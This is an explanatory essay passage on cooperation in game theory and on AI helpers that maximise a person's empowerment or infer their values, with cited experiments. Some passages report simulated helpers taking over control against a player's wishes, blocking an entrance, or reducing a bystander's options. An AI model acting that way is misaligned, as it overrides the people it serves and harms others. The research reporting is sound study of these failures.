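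Istrate suggests that "the same action" could mean following the same program. For example, each friend tosses a coin and tells the other the result. They go to Bach if the coins match and to Stravinsky if not, so each has an expected utility of 2.5. The program treats the friends alike, but choosing it requires knowing that both want to meet. Istrate defines such programs only for games with enough symmetry, and doubts that a practical definition exists for games in general. If the players have different sets of actions, someone must first define what counts as doing the same thing.

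People at work often cooperate best by doing different jobs, and Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre argue that simple Kantian equilibrium fails in such cases. If a cook and a waiter each choose the job they would like everyone to do, the restaurant will have either no cook or no waiter.

### Scaling everyone's contribution

When players have different preferences, a simple Kantian equilibrium generally doesn't exist, as Roemer (2018) acknowledges. His alternative, from *Kantian Equilibrium* (Roemer, 2010), lets players contribute different amounts E₁, …, Eₙ. These amounts are a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium if, for every player i,

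u_i(rE₁, …, rEₙ) is highest at r = 1.

At an equilibrium, no player would prefer that everyone's contribution grow or shrink by the same factor. Each player can check its own preference using only its own utility function, and rescaling that function doesn't change the answer. But a set of contributions has to pass every player's check to be an equilibrium, so one player can't find an equilibrium from its own utility alone.

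Sloev and Lianos (2026) show in *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization* that the test also depends on where we start counting contributions. In a game of the kind they study, two players contribute to a common project. Contributing x lowers a player's own utility by x²/2, and each unit contributed by either player raises both players' utility by 1. A selfish player contributes 1 whatever the other does, and two selfish players get 1.5 each. Two Kantians can contribute 2 each and get 2 each.

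When a Kantian meets a selfish player, the Kantian imagines scaling both contributions, although the selfish player's contribution stays at 1. The Kantian contributes about 1.62 and gets 1.31, while the selfish player gets 2.12.

Now suppose Kantians count only contributions above the selfish level of 1. The selfish player's extra contribution is 0, which stays 0 when multiplied by any factor. The Kantian therefore compares its options with the other player's contribution held fixed, as a selfish player would, and contributes 1. Both players get 1.5. Two Kantians can still get 2 each, but both contributing nothing extra also passes their test, so they have to coordinate on the better result.

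Starting the count at the selfish contribution therefore protects Kantians from exploitation. In this game, a player can work out that starting point from its own payoffs, because the best selfish contribution doesn't depend on what the other player does. But the Kantian test gives no reason to start from 1 rather than 0.

### Seeing only how similar the players are

If similarity affects how the players act, we no longer have to argue about what we can infer from one player's choice about the other's. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), two people each submit a policy to play for them. Before acting, each policy receives a single number that measures how different the two policies are, possibly with some random error, but it has no access to the other policy's code. Choosing the policies is an ordinary game between the two people, so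 we can look for its Nash equilibria.

In the simplest example, each player either gives the other 3 by cooperating or gives itself 1 by defecting. Mutual cooperation therefore gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4. Each policy receives a number and cooperates if that number is no higher than the policy's threshold. The number is the gap between the two policies' thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player.

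If both thresholds are 1, the gap is 0 and both players always cooperate. Suppose B lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect more often. The gap is now 0.1, so A cooperates 90% of the time and B cooperates 80%. B gains 0.2 from its own defections but loses 0.3 from A's, so lowering the threshold leaves B worse off by 0.1.

The same policies do less well with the payoffs of the running game. If B lowers its threshold from 1 to 0.9, its expected payoff rises from 3 to 3.08, because exploiting a cooperator gains 2 in this game instead of 1. The highest threshold the players can share in equilibrium is 2/3, where each cooperates two thirds of the time and expects about 2.56. So the players' payoffs determine how much cooperation a given measure of similarity can support, even if the policies contain no utilities.

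Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these games. If a pair of strategies gives each player at least its minmax value, then for some measure of difference there is an equilibrium in which the players use those strategies. The proof works like Tennenholtz's for programs, except that the policies receive a number instead of comparing texts. The number is 0 if both players submitted the chosen policies and 1 otherwise, and each policy punishes the other player when it receives 1. As in Tennenholtz's proof, whoever writes the punishments has to know what the other player dislikes.

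The theorem allows some strange measures of similarity. Under some of them, one player can always cooperate while the other cooperates only two thirds of the time. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore require the measure to treat the players symmetrically, to rate a policy as most similar to its own copy, and to let a player appear as different as possible while playing any strategy.

With such a measure, both players get the same payoff in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium Pareto-improves on. This is basically because a player who was getting less could submit a copy of the other's policy and do better. The theorem applies only to symmetric games where each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff, whatever the other player does. The example above meets this condition, but the running game doesn't, because B gains 2 by defecting when A cooperates and only 1 when A defects.

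Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. They built a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each action is a mathematical function, and a player cooperates more the closer its function is to a target function. Each player gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −5 for mutual defection. They trained the two networks in turn, each to raise only its own payoff against the other.

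Players that started from random networks generally ended up defecting, with an average payoff of about −5.26 over 26 runs. The researchers then added a first stage in which each network was trained to do well both against a copy of itself and against random networks. With this addition, the players reached a partly cooperative equilibrium in 26 of 28 runs, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77. They cooperated almost fully at the start of the second stage but soon unlearned some of this cooperation.

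Training against a copy is a practical version of Hofstadter's question, because the network learns from its own payoff what happens when both players do the same thing. But the researchers gave the players the ability to detect similarity, decided how to measure it, and allowed a copy of one player's network to take the other's place.

### Raising your own payoff when the other player reacts

Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, study a simpler way in which selfish learning can lead to cooperation. Each player chooses a number, θ_A or θ_B, and both numbers affect how both players act. A cooperates with probability

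p_A = σ(θ_A + γθ_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

and B's probability has the same form with θ_A and θ_B exchanged. The coupling γ measures how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the other's number. If γ is 0, each player's number affects only its own behaviour. The players repeatedly adjust their numbers, each in the direction that raises its own payoff.

Suppose both numbers are 0, so both players cooperate half the time. If A raises θ_A by a small amount h, its own probability of cooperating rises by h/4, and B's rises by γh/4. Against an opponent who cooperates half the time, each unit of A's own cooperation costs it (T + P − R − S)/2, where T, R, P and S are the temptation, reward, punishment and sucker payoffs. Each unit of B's cooperation is worth (R + T − P − S)/2 to A. If this second amount is positive, A gains by raising θ_A when γ is above

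γ* = (T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S).

In the running game, A's cooperation lowers A's payoff by 1.5 and B's cooperation raises it by 3.5, so the threshold is γ* = 1.5/3.5 = 3/7. Doubling a player's payoffs doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the threshold stays the same.

The formula holds only near the midpoint. If both players cooperate with probability p, the same calculation gives a threshold of (1 + p)/(4 − p), which rises from 1/4 near full defection to 2/3 near full cooperation. With γ = 1/2, two players who keep their cooperation probabilities equal will therefore increase them only until p = 2/3. The similarity thresholds lead to the same limit because there, too, A's cooperation falls half as fast as B's when B cooperates less often.

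Even learning that leads to full cooperation doesn't always reach an equilibrium. Todorov and colleagues let the players choose numbers from −5 to 5 and tested whether either would gain by leaving the point where both choose 5. Neither would with γ = 1.5, but with γ = 0.7 either player could raise its payoff by about 1 by choosing a much lower number. For example, a player who switched to −5 would cooperate only about 18% of the time, while the other would still cooperate about 82% of the time. A player taking small steps wouldn't find this gain, because its payoff falls slightly before it rises.

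A's incentive to cooperate comes from B's sensitivity to θ_A, and A doesn't control that sensitivity. Todorov and colleagues set γ themselves in these experiments. Using a positive γ also assumes that the players' actions are already matched up correctly. In the game with B's payoffs swapped, A's cooperation hurts B, so B lowers θ_B from the midpoint for every γ of 0 or more.

In a further experiment, a small neural network determined how each player used the two numbers, and the players could also learn the strength of the coupling. If the coupling started at 1.5 times each player's sensitivity to its own number, the players reached high total payoffs. If both sensitivities started at 0, the players didn't reliably learn to cooperate by trying to raise their own payoffs, even though the networks could represent the right kind of coupling.

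### Learners who never see the other player's payoffs

So far, someone has had to supply matching action names, a measure of similarity or a coupling. We can also ask what players could learn in an arbitrary game without these. Economists call a learning rule uncoupled if each player's adjustments may depend on its own utility function and on what the others do, but not on the others' utility functions.

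Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that a large class of uncoupled rules can't guarantee that players reach a Nash equilibrium. In their model, players change their mixed strategies continuously over time, without memory or randomness. The direction and speed of each player's change depend smoothly on the current strategies and the player's own utility function. No uncoupled rule of this kind can lead players to the equilibrium in every game with exactly one Nash equilibrium if small departures from it must also die away exponentially.

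One difficulty is that a player doesn't know when to stop adjusting. Suppose A is playing its only best response to B's current action. For some possible u_B, B would choose that action whatever A did, so the current pair would be the only Nash equilibrium and A would have to keep its action. But A can't see u_B, so it must also keep its action for now even if B is about to change. Hart and Mas-Colell show that constraints like this can make it impossible for the players to settle at the equilibrium, for example in some games where three players have two actions each.

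In 2006, Hart and Mas-Colell described an uncoupled rule that uses randomness and remembers two rounds. A player repeats its action if everybody did the same thing in both rounds and its action was a best response. Otherwise, it picks an action at random. The players eventually reach a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, if one exists, and stay there. They end up at mutual defection in the running game, and may get stuck hunting hare in the Stag Hunt.

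Another simple rule, regret matching, leads to a broader kind of equilibrium. After each round, a player calculates how much more it would have earned on average if it had played each alternative action every time it played its latest one. If this regret is positive for an alternative, the player switches to it with a probability proportional to the regret. The player needs to know its own utility function and everyone's past actions, but not the other players' utility functions.

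Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2000 that if everyone uses this rule, the long-run frequencies of the players' joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator picks a combination of actions at random and privately tells each player its own action. No player can gain by ignoring this advice if the others follow it. In the driving game, the mediator could toss a coin to decide whether to tell both drivers to keep left or both to keep right.

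Regret matching doesn't produce cooperation in the running game. A player always regrets having cooperated and never regrets having defected, so each player eventually switches to defecting and never switches back. Mutual defection is also the game's only correlated equilibrium, because defecting gives a player more utility whatever the mediator has told the other player.

### Learning to reach the highest total

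Jason Marden, Peyton Young and Lucy Pao found a rule that leads to mutual cooperation in the running game. Each player knows only what it did and what payoff it received, which must be at least 0 and less than 1.

Each player remembers a usual action and a usual payoff, and is either content or discontented. The rule uses a small number ε.

1. A content player repeats its usual action, except for very rare experiments. It stays content if its action and payoff are the same as usual.
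2. If either has changed, it accepts the new action and payoff as usual with probability ε^(1 − u), where u is the new payoff. Otherwise, it becomes discontented.
3. A discontented player chooses its action at random and then decides whether to accept the result in the same way.

Their theorem requires that, whatever everybody is currently doing, any group that doesn't include everyone can affect the payoff of somebody outside it by changing its actions. If this holds and experiments are rare enough, then as ε approaches 0, the players spend almost all their time at the combinations of actions with the highest total payoff.

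To see how the rule works in the running game, divide all the payoffs by 10 and let ε be 0.01. When A experiments, both players' payoffs change, and both usually become discontented. They then act at random until both accept a result. At mutual cooperation, the probability that both accept is

ε^(1 − 0.3) · ε^(1 − 0.3) = ε^1.4,

or about 0.16%. It is ε^1.5, or 0.1%, when one player exploits the other, and ε^1.8, or about 0.025%, at mutual defection. The exponents add up, so the most acceptable outcome is the one with the highest total. As ε gets smaller, this outcome's advantage grows.

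The result therefore depends on the scale of each player's payoffs. Dividing A's payoffs by 20 instead of 10 leaves A's preferences unchanged, but the highest total now comes from B exploiting A (0.5, against 0.45 for mutual cooperation), as it did when we doubled B's payoffs. The players will then spend most of their time in that outcome. Neither player has compared its utility with the other's, but the two scales determine how much each player's utility counts in the total.

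We could require every player to use a scale from 0 for its worst outcome to just under 1 for its best. This restores mutual cooperation in the running game. But like Karpus and Radzvilas's measure of mutual advantage, this scale still requires comparing the players. An outcome that nobody would choose can also change the comparison.

The rule also relies on the players using their true utilities. Suppose we divide A's payoffs by 10 again, but B runs its learning rule as if exploiting A were worth 0.99, mutual cooperation 0.01 and the other two outcomes 0. The theorem still applies, because each player can always change the other's payoff by switching actions. The total when B exploits A is now 0.99, and no other outcome has a total above 0.5. As ε approaches 0, B therefore gets its favourite outcome almost all the time, and A can't detect B's false utilities because it sees only its own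 payoffs.

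## Can you help a player whose utility you do not know?

A player can use its own utility as a guide to another's only if the two are in similar positions. Otherwise, B has to help A without knowing A's utility, u_A, and can't calculate its own Kosoy coefficient. B can still give A more options and let A choose, or watch how A behaves and infer what A wants.

The reservoir game shows why giving A options is attractive. If B gives A the key to the gate instead of tossing a coin, a farmer who doesn't help with the dam gets 4 instead of 2.5, and B never has to find out whether A grows rice or wheat.

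### The opportunity criterion

Economists usually judge an economy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, which is difficult if those preferences are inconsistent. If someone leaves crisps off a shopping list and then buys them at the till, it isn't clear which choice shows what is good for them. In *The opportunity criterion* (2004), the economist Robert Sugden proposed judging an economy by people's opportunities instead. According to *Taking psychology seriously*, a later critique, he holds that more opportunity is in each person's interest, whether or not their decisions reveal well-ordered preferences.

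In Sugden's model, rational traders compete for profits by dealing with consumers who may be inconsistent, and the economy satisfies his criterion in equilibrium. In *Characterising competitive equilibrium in terms of opportunity*, Sugden (2016) proved a similar result for a stronger criterion, modelled on the idea that no group of people should be able to do better by trading among themselves. A market meets this stronger criterion if everybody faces the same prices and supply equals demand.

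Opportunities are easy to compare when new options are added to the old ones. If B adds tea to a menu of coffee and water, A can still have everything it could have before, so B doesn't need to know any utilities. But suppose B must offer either tea and coffee or juice, milk and water. Neither menu contains the other, so B needs a way to measure how much choice each gives A.

### Counting the states A can reach

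One measure is the number of states A could be in after n moves, where a state describes the whole situation, such as the position of everything on a grid. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) call this discrete choice in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*. They also use a version that accounts for how likely A is to reach each state.

A year earlier, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, had built helpers that raise a person's empowerment, a quantity that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005:

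empowerment(s) = max I(A's next n actions; final state | s).

I is the mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing A's actions reduces uncertainty about the state A ends up in. The maximum is over all the ways A could choose its actions. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states A can reach. If the wind alone determines where A ends up, A's empowerment is 0, even if A could end up in many different states.

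For example, A is on square 2 in a row of five squares, and there are boxes on squares 1 and 3. In each move, A can stay or step to a free neighbouring square. B can remove one of the boxes.

| B's action | Squares A can reach in one move | Squares A can reach in three moves | Empowerment over three moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove neither box | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Remove the box on square 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 bit |
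| Remove the box on square 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 bits |

If B looks three moves ahead, it removes the box on square 3. This doesn't help A if A wants to go to square 1. But if A is equally likely to want any of the other four squares, B has made the better choice, because A can now reach three of them. If B looks only one move ahead, it has no reason to prefer removing either box.

### Tests with people and simulated players

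Du and colleagues tested the idea on a larger grid, where blocks trapped a simulated person trying to reach a goal. The helper could move the blocks but couldn't see the goal. The researchers compared a helper that maximised empowerment with helpers that tried to infer the goal from the person's moves. Here are the results of 100 trials with the person trapped in the centre.

| Helper | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
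|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from all the squares | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The helpers that tried to infer the person's goal failed when they put a block on it by mistake. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the helpers no further evidence about the goal. A helper that maximised empowerment avoided this, but the person took longer to reach the goal.

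In a second experiment, 20 people shared the controls with a program in Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player has to land a spacecraft between two flags. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary program and 33% with one that also received a reward for a rough measure of empowerment. They said that the second program made parts of the task easier, but their ratings of how much control they had didn't differ significantly after correction for the number of questions asked. Both programs' rewards also partly reflected what players wanted, because they included a reward for landing at the right place, although the programs weren't given its location.

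Franzmeyer and colleagues trained a helper to maximise the choices available to another player, the leader. In one grid, the helper learned to stand on a switch that held a door open so the leader could reach an apple. In a foraging game, the leader did about as well as with a helper rewarded for the leader's apples. In a game of tag, the leader did better than with a helper rewarded for the leader's success, perhaps because the leader's available choices changed at every step, while the ordinary reward changed only when somebody caught the leader.

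In these last two games, the researchers measured the leader's choice from its probability of taking each action. The leader had already learned those probabilities by pursuing its own rewards, so the measure could contain some information about those rewards.

### When more options don't help

Some helpers in the same experiments got in the player's way. When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight in the landing game, the program took over and hovered, because a stable craft in the air can reach more places than one on the ground. This kept other outcomes available but prevented the landing the player wanted.

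Franzmeyer and colleagues found a similar problem when they put the apple in a dead end. A helper that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance, because the leader would have had fewer choices inside. A helper with a longer horizon and more weight on the future kept out of the way. But someone who didn't know that the leader wanted the apple would have had no reason to call blocking the entrance a failure, or to prefer the longer horizon.

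Franzmeyer and colleagues defend the approach by pointing out that players with very different goals often need the same things, such as resources and freedom of movement. They cite a theorem by Turner and colleagues that, in environments with certain symmetries, the action that leads to more states is better for most possible goals. This supports B's bet in the row of squares, but they acknowledge that the theorem doesn't guarantee that more choice will help any particular player.

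People may also prefer not to have an option. A smoker who is trying to quit may not want cigarettes in the house. Sugden's criterion assumes that both opportunity and responsibility have moral value, so he can answer that the smoker is responsible for what they do with the cigarettes. That seems a good reason not to take options away, but bringing cigarettes to someone who is trying to quit is still a strange way to help. *Taking psychology seriously* calls Sugden's proposal a step in the right direction that makes too little use of what psychologists know.

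In games, extra options can hurt even players who never make mistakes. Suppose A and B start with a version of the running game in which both can only cooperate, so each gets 3. If we let both defect as well, each has more actions but gets 1 in equilibrium. A defender could reply that A's real opportunities have shrunk, since A could previously be sure of 3 and can now be sure of only 1. This reply is fair, but it depends on u_A, which we are assumed not to know.

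### Which differences count?

Du and colleagues give an example with four doors, one of which is too small for the person to use, while two of the others lead to the same place. Opening all four gives the person no more empowerment than opening two usable doors that lead to different places. So empowerment is a better measure than the number of open doors, but it still depends on which states count as different.

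Suppose we put a dial with ten settings under the box on square 1, and A can turn it to any setting in one move. If B removes that box, A can reach 20 states in three moves, because it can end up on either of two squares with the dial at any setting. If B removes the other box, A can still reach only 4 states. B will therefore let A use the dial instead of letting it walk to the other end of the row. We could leave the dial out of the description only if we already knew that A didn't care about it.

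Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, count goals instead of states. A goal is a set of states that a person might want to bring about, and every state must belong to at least one goal. A person's power is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)²,

where the sum runs over all the possible goals g, and C(g) is the probability that the person achieves g, with a discount for delay. If a person can immediately achieve any one of k goals for certain, their power is log₂ k bits. The square favours reliable options. Ignoring delay, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes, is worth log₂(4 · ¼) = 0 bits.

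B can therefore ignore the dial by leaving its settings out of the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest drawing up the list from what language models have learned about human goals. B then needs no information about A in particular, but it must know what people tend to want. It also needs a model of how people with each goal would act.

### Helping without asking for instructions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies empowerment to a more practical task, training a program that suggests code to programmers. Such programs often write a long block of code that starts out right but then does something the programmer didn't intend. A better assistant would write the predictable parts and stop when the programmer has a decision to make.

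To train the assistant, Ellis and colleagues took code that people had written and used a language model to estimate how likely each continuation was. They chose the longest continuation whose probability was above a threshold. For example, if the threshold is 1/8 and the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, the probability of the first three together is about 0.5, but adding the fourth reduces it to 0.05, so the assistant learns to write the first three pieces and stop.

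In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted 26% less of the accepted text. The results are good evidence that programmers like an assistant that stops at the right time, but weaker evidence for maximising the number of states a person can reach, because the training method never counts those states. Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment as a stand-in for the person's reward function.

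### When helping A takes options away from someone else

A helper that gives A more options can take options away from C, a bystander. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) generated 400 small grids with movable boxes, then trained helpers for A in each. The table gives the percentage of grids in which C's empowerment was lower with the trained helper than with one that acted at random.

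| What the helper can do | Helper maximises A's empowerment | Helper infers A's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze C | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the two kinds of helper is statistically significant only in the last two rows. In some grids, the helper stayed on C's goal. In others, C started behind a box and the helper left C there, since freeing C did nothing for A. Yang and colleagues think that helpers that inferred A's goal froze C so often because C's movements got in A's way. The other helpers calculated A's empowerment on the assumption that C moves at random, so they had less to gain from freezing C.

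These are simple grids with simulated players, so the percentages don't estimate how often real assistants would harm bystanders. The results do show that a helper can reduce C's options without intending to.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues tried maximising the sum of A's and C's empowerment in 106 grids where helping A alone had disempowered C. C's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but A achieved significantly less. They gave A and C equal weight, and they point out that there is no correct answer about whom to prioritise. Weighing one player's empowerment against another's raises the same exchange-rate problem as weighing their utilities, even though empowerment is measured in bits.

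Heitzig and Potham deal with this by giving more weight to people with less power. They combine the powers I_A, I_C and so on into

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum runs over people and ξ is a positive number. Take ξ = 1. If A and C can each choose among 4 goals, each has 2 bits and P is 1. If A can choose among 16 and C has only 1, the total is still 4 bits, but P falls to about −0.09. A helper that maximises P would therefore share the options equally.

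Heitzig and Potham note that C(g) always lies between 0 and 1, so nobody can dominate the total by having enormous utilities. But the formula does this by counting one of A's goals the same as one of C's, even if A is desperate to achieve it and C hardly cares. They argue for their formulas from a list of conditions and leave experimental tests to a companion paper.

### Inferring what the other player values

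B could instead try to learn u_A from A's behaviour. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed a player called the Bayesian Reciprocator, which learns how much others care about each other's payoffs. If B is a Bayesian Reciprocator, its utility is

u_B = R_B + b · R_A,

where R_B and R_A are the two players' own payoffs and b is the probability, in B's view, that A is also a Bayesian Reciprocator. B therefore cares about A to the extent that it thinks A cares about others in the same way.

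Suppose B can give up 1 to give A 3. B's utility changes by −1 + 3b, so B gives if b is above 1/3. Bayesian Reciprocators start with b = 1/2, so B gives at first. In the simplest version, B thinks A may also be selfish or altruistic, with probability 1/4 each. A selfish player cares only about its own payoff, and an altruist values everyone's payoff equally.

Now suppose it's A's turn and A keeps its money. For illustration, let players take the wrong action one time in ten. A selfish player would keep with probability 0.9, but an altruist or a Bayesian Reciprocator that hasn't learned anything about B would do so with probability 0.1. By Bayes' rule,

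b = (0.5 · 0.1) / (0.5 · 0.1 + 0.25 · 0.1 + 0.25 · 0.9) = 1/6,

so B stops giving. If A gives instead, b rises to about 0.64. But if B had refused to give first, A's refusal would be less damning, because another Bayesian Reciprocator might have refused too. B therefore has to consider what A believes about B. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs by assuming that the players know which interactions they have both seen.

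The researchers tested the Bayesian Reciprocator in a new game at each interaction. In each game, one player chooses among a random number of actions, with random costs to itself and random benefits to one or two others. No action is labeled "cooperate", so a rule like tit-for-tat can't be applied directly. They then simulated a population of ten players in which successful types became more common. Bayesian Reciprocators became the most common type when each pair interacted at least three times. With nine interactions, they outcompeted selfish players as long as fewer than about 30% of actions were errors. They could also succeed when each pair met only once, if enough interactions were visible to others. But selfish players took over when observers misperceived at least 7.5% of the actions.

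The researchers had to return to the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where the actions have labels, to compare the Bayesian Reciprocator with fixed strategies. Its competitors included tit-for-tat, players who always cooperate or always defect, and "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats its last action after a good result and changes it after a bad one. The cooperative fixed strategies failed when more than 10% of actions were errors. The Bayesian Reciprocator still won at error rates two to three times as high, because it could treat an occasional defection as an accident. Players who always defect remained the most common type when the games were very short or the error rate was very high.

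The Bayesian Reciprocator had an advantage, though, because its initial beliefs included every type of player in the competition. In Du and colleagues' grid, helpers did much worse when their list of possible goals left out the right one.

### What choices reveal

The Bayesian Reciprocator infers only one part of u_A, the weight A gives to other people's payoffs. It is given every player's payoff from each action. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues acknowledge that real people also differ in their tastes for food, humour and work, but leave these out of the model.

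The payoffs also have to be in a common unit. If we measure A's payoffs on a scale half as large, B's gift is worth 1.5 instead of 3. B then gives only if b is above 2/3, so it keeps its money at the start, although A's preferences haven't changed.

B must also assume something about how A's preferences lead to its choices. The Bayesian Reciprocator assumes that other players maximise their utility or follow one of a known set of fixed strategies, apart from random errors. But A's errors may not be random. Suppose A grows wheat in a second field but floods it because A has confused the open and shut positions of the sluice. B will wrongly conclude that A grows rice there, and will become more confident each time A repeats the mistake.

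A may also want B to draw the wrong conclusion. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can fake being a Bayesian Reciprocator without adopting its behaviour. But a player could adopt that behaviour for months to earn B's trust, then defect when the stakes were high. The selfish players in their model would not do this, because they maximise their payoff in the current interaction.

Heitzig and Potham avoid inferring A's actual goals because they think people's goals change and behaviour doesn't identify them. Du and colleagues would rather combine inferring goals with maximising empowerment. When their goal-inferring helper had put a block on the goal and the person was waiting beside it, the helper had nothing more to learn by watching. If it had switched to maximising empowerment then, it would have moved the block, and the person could have reached the goal.
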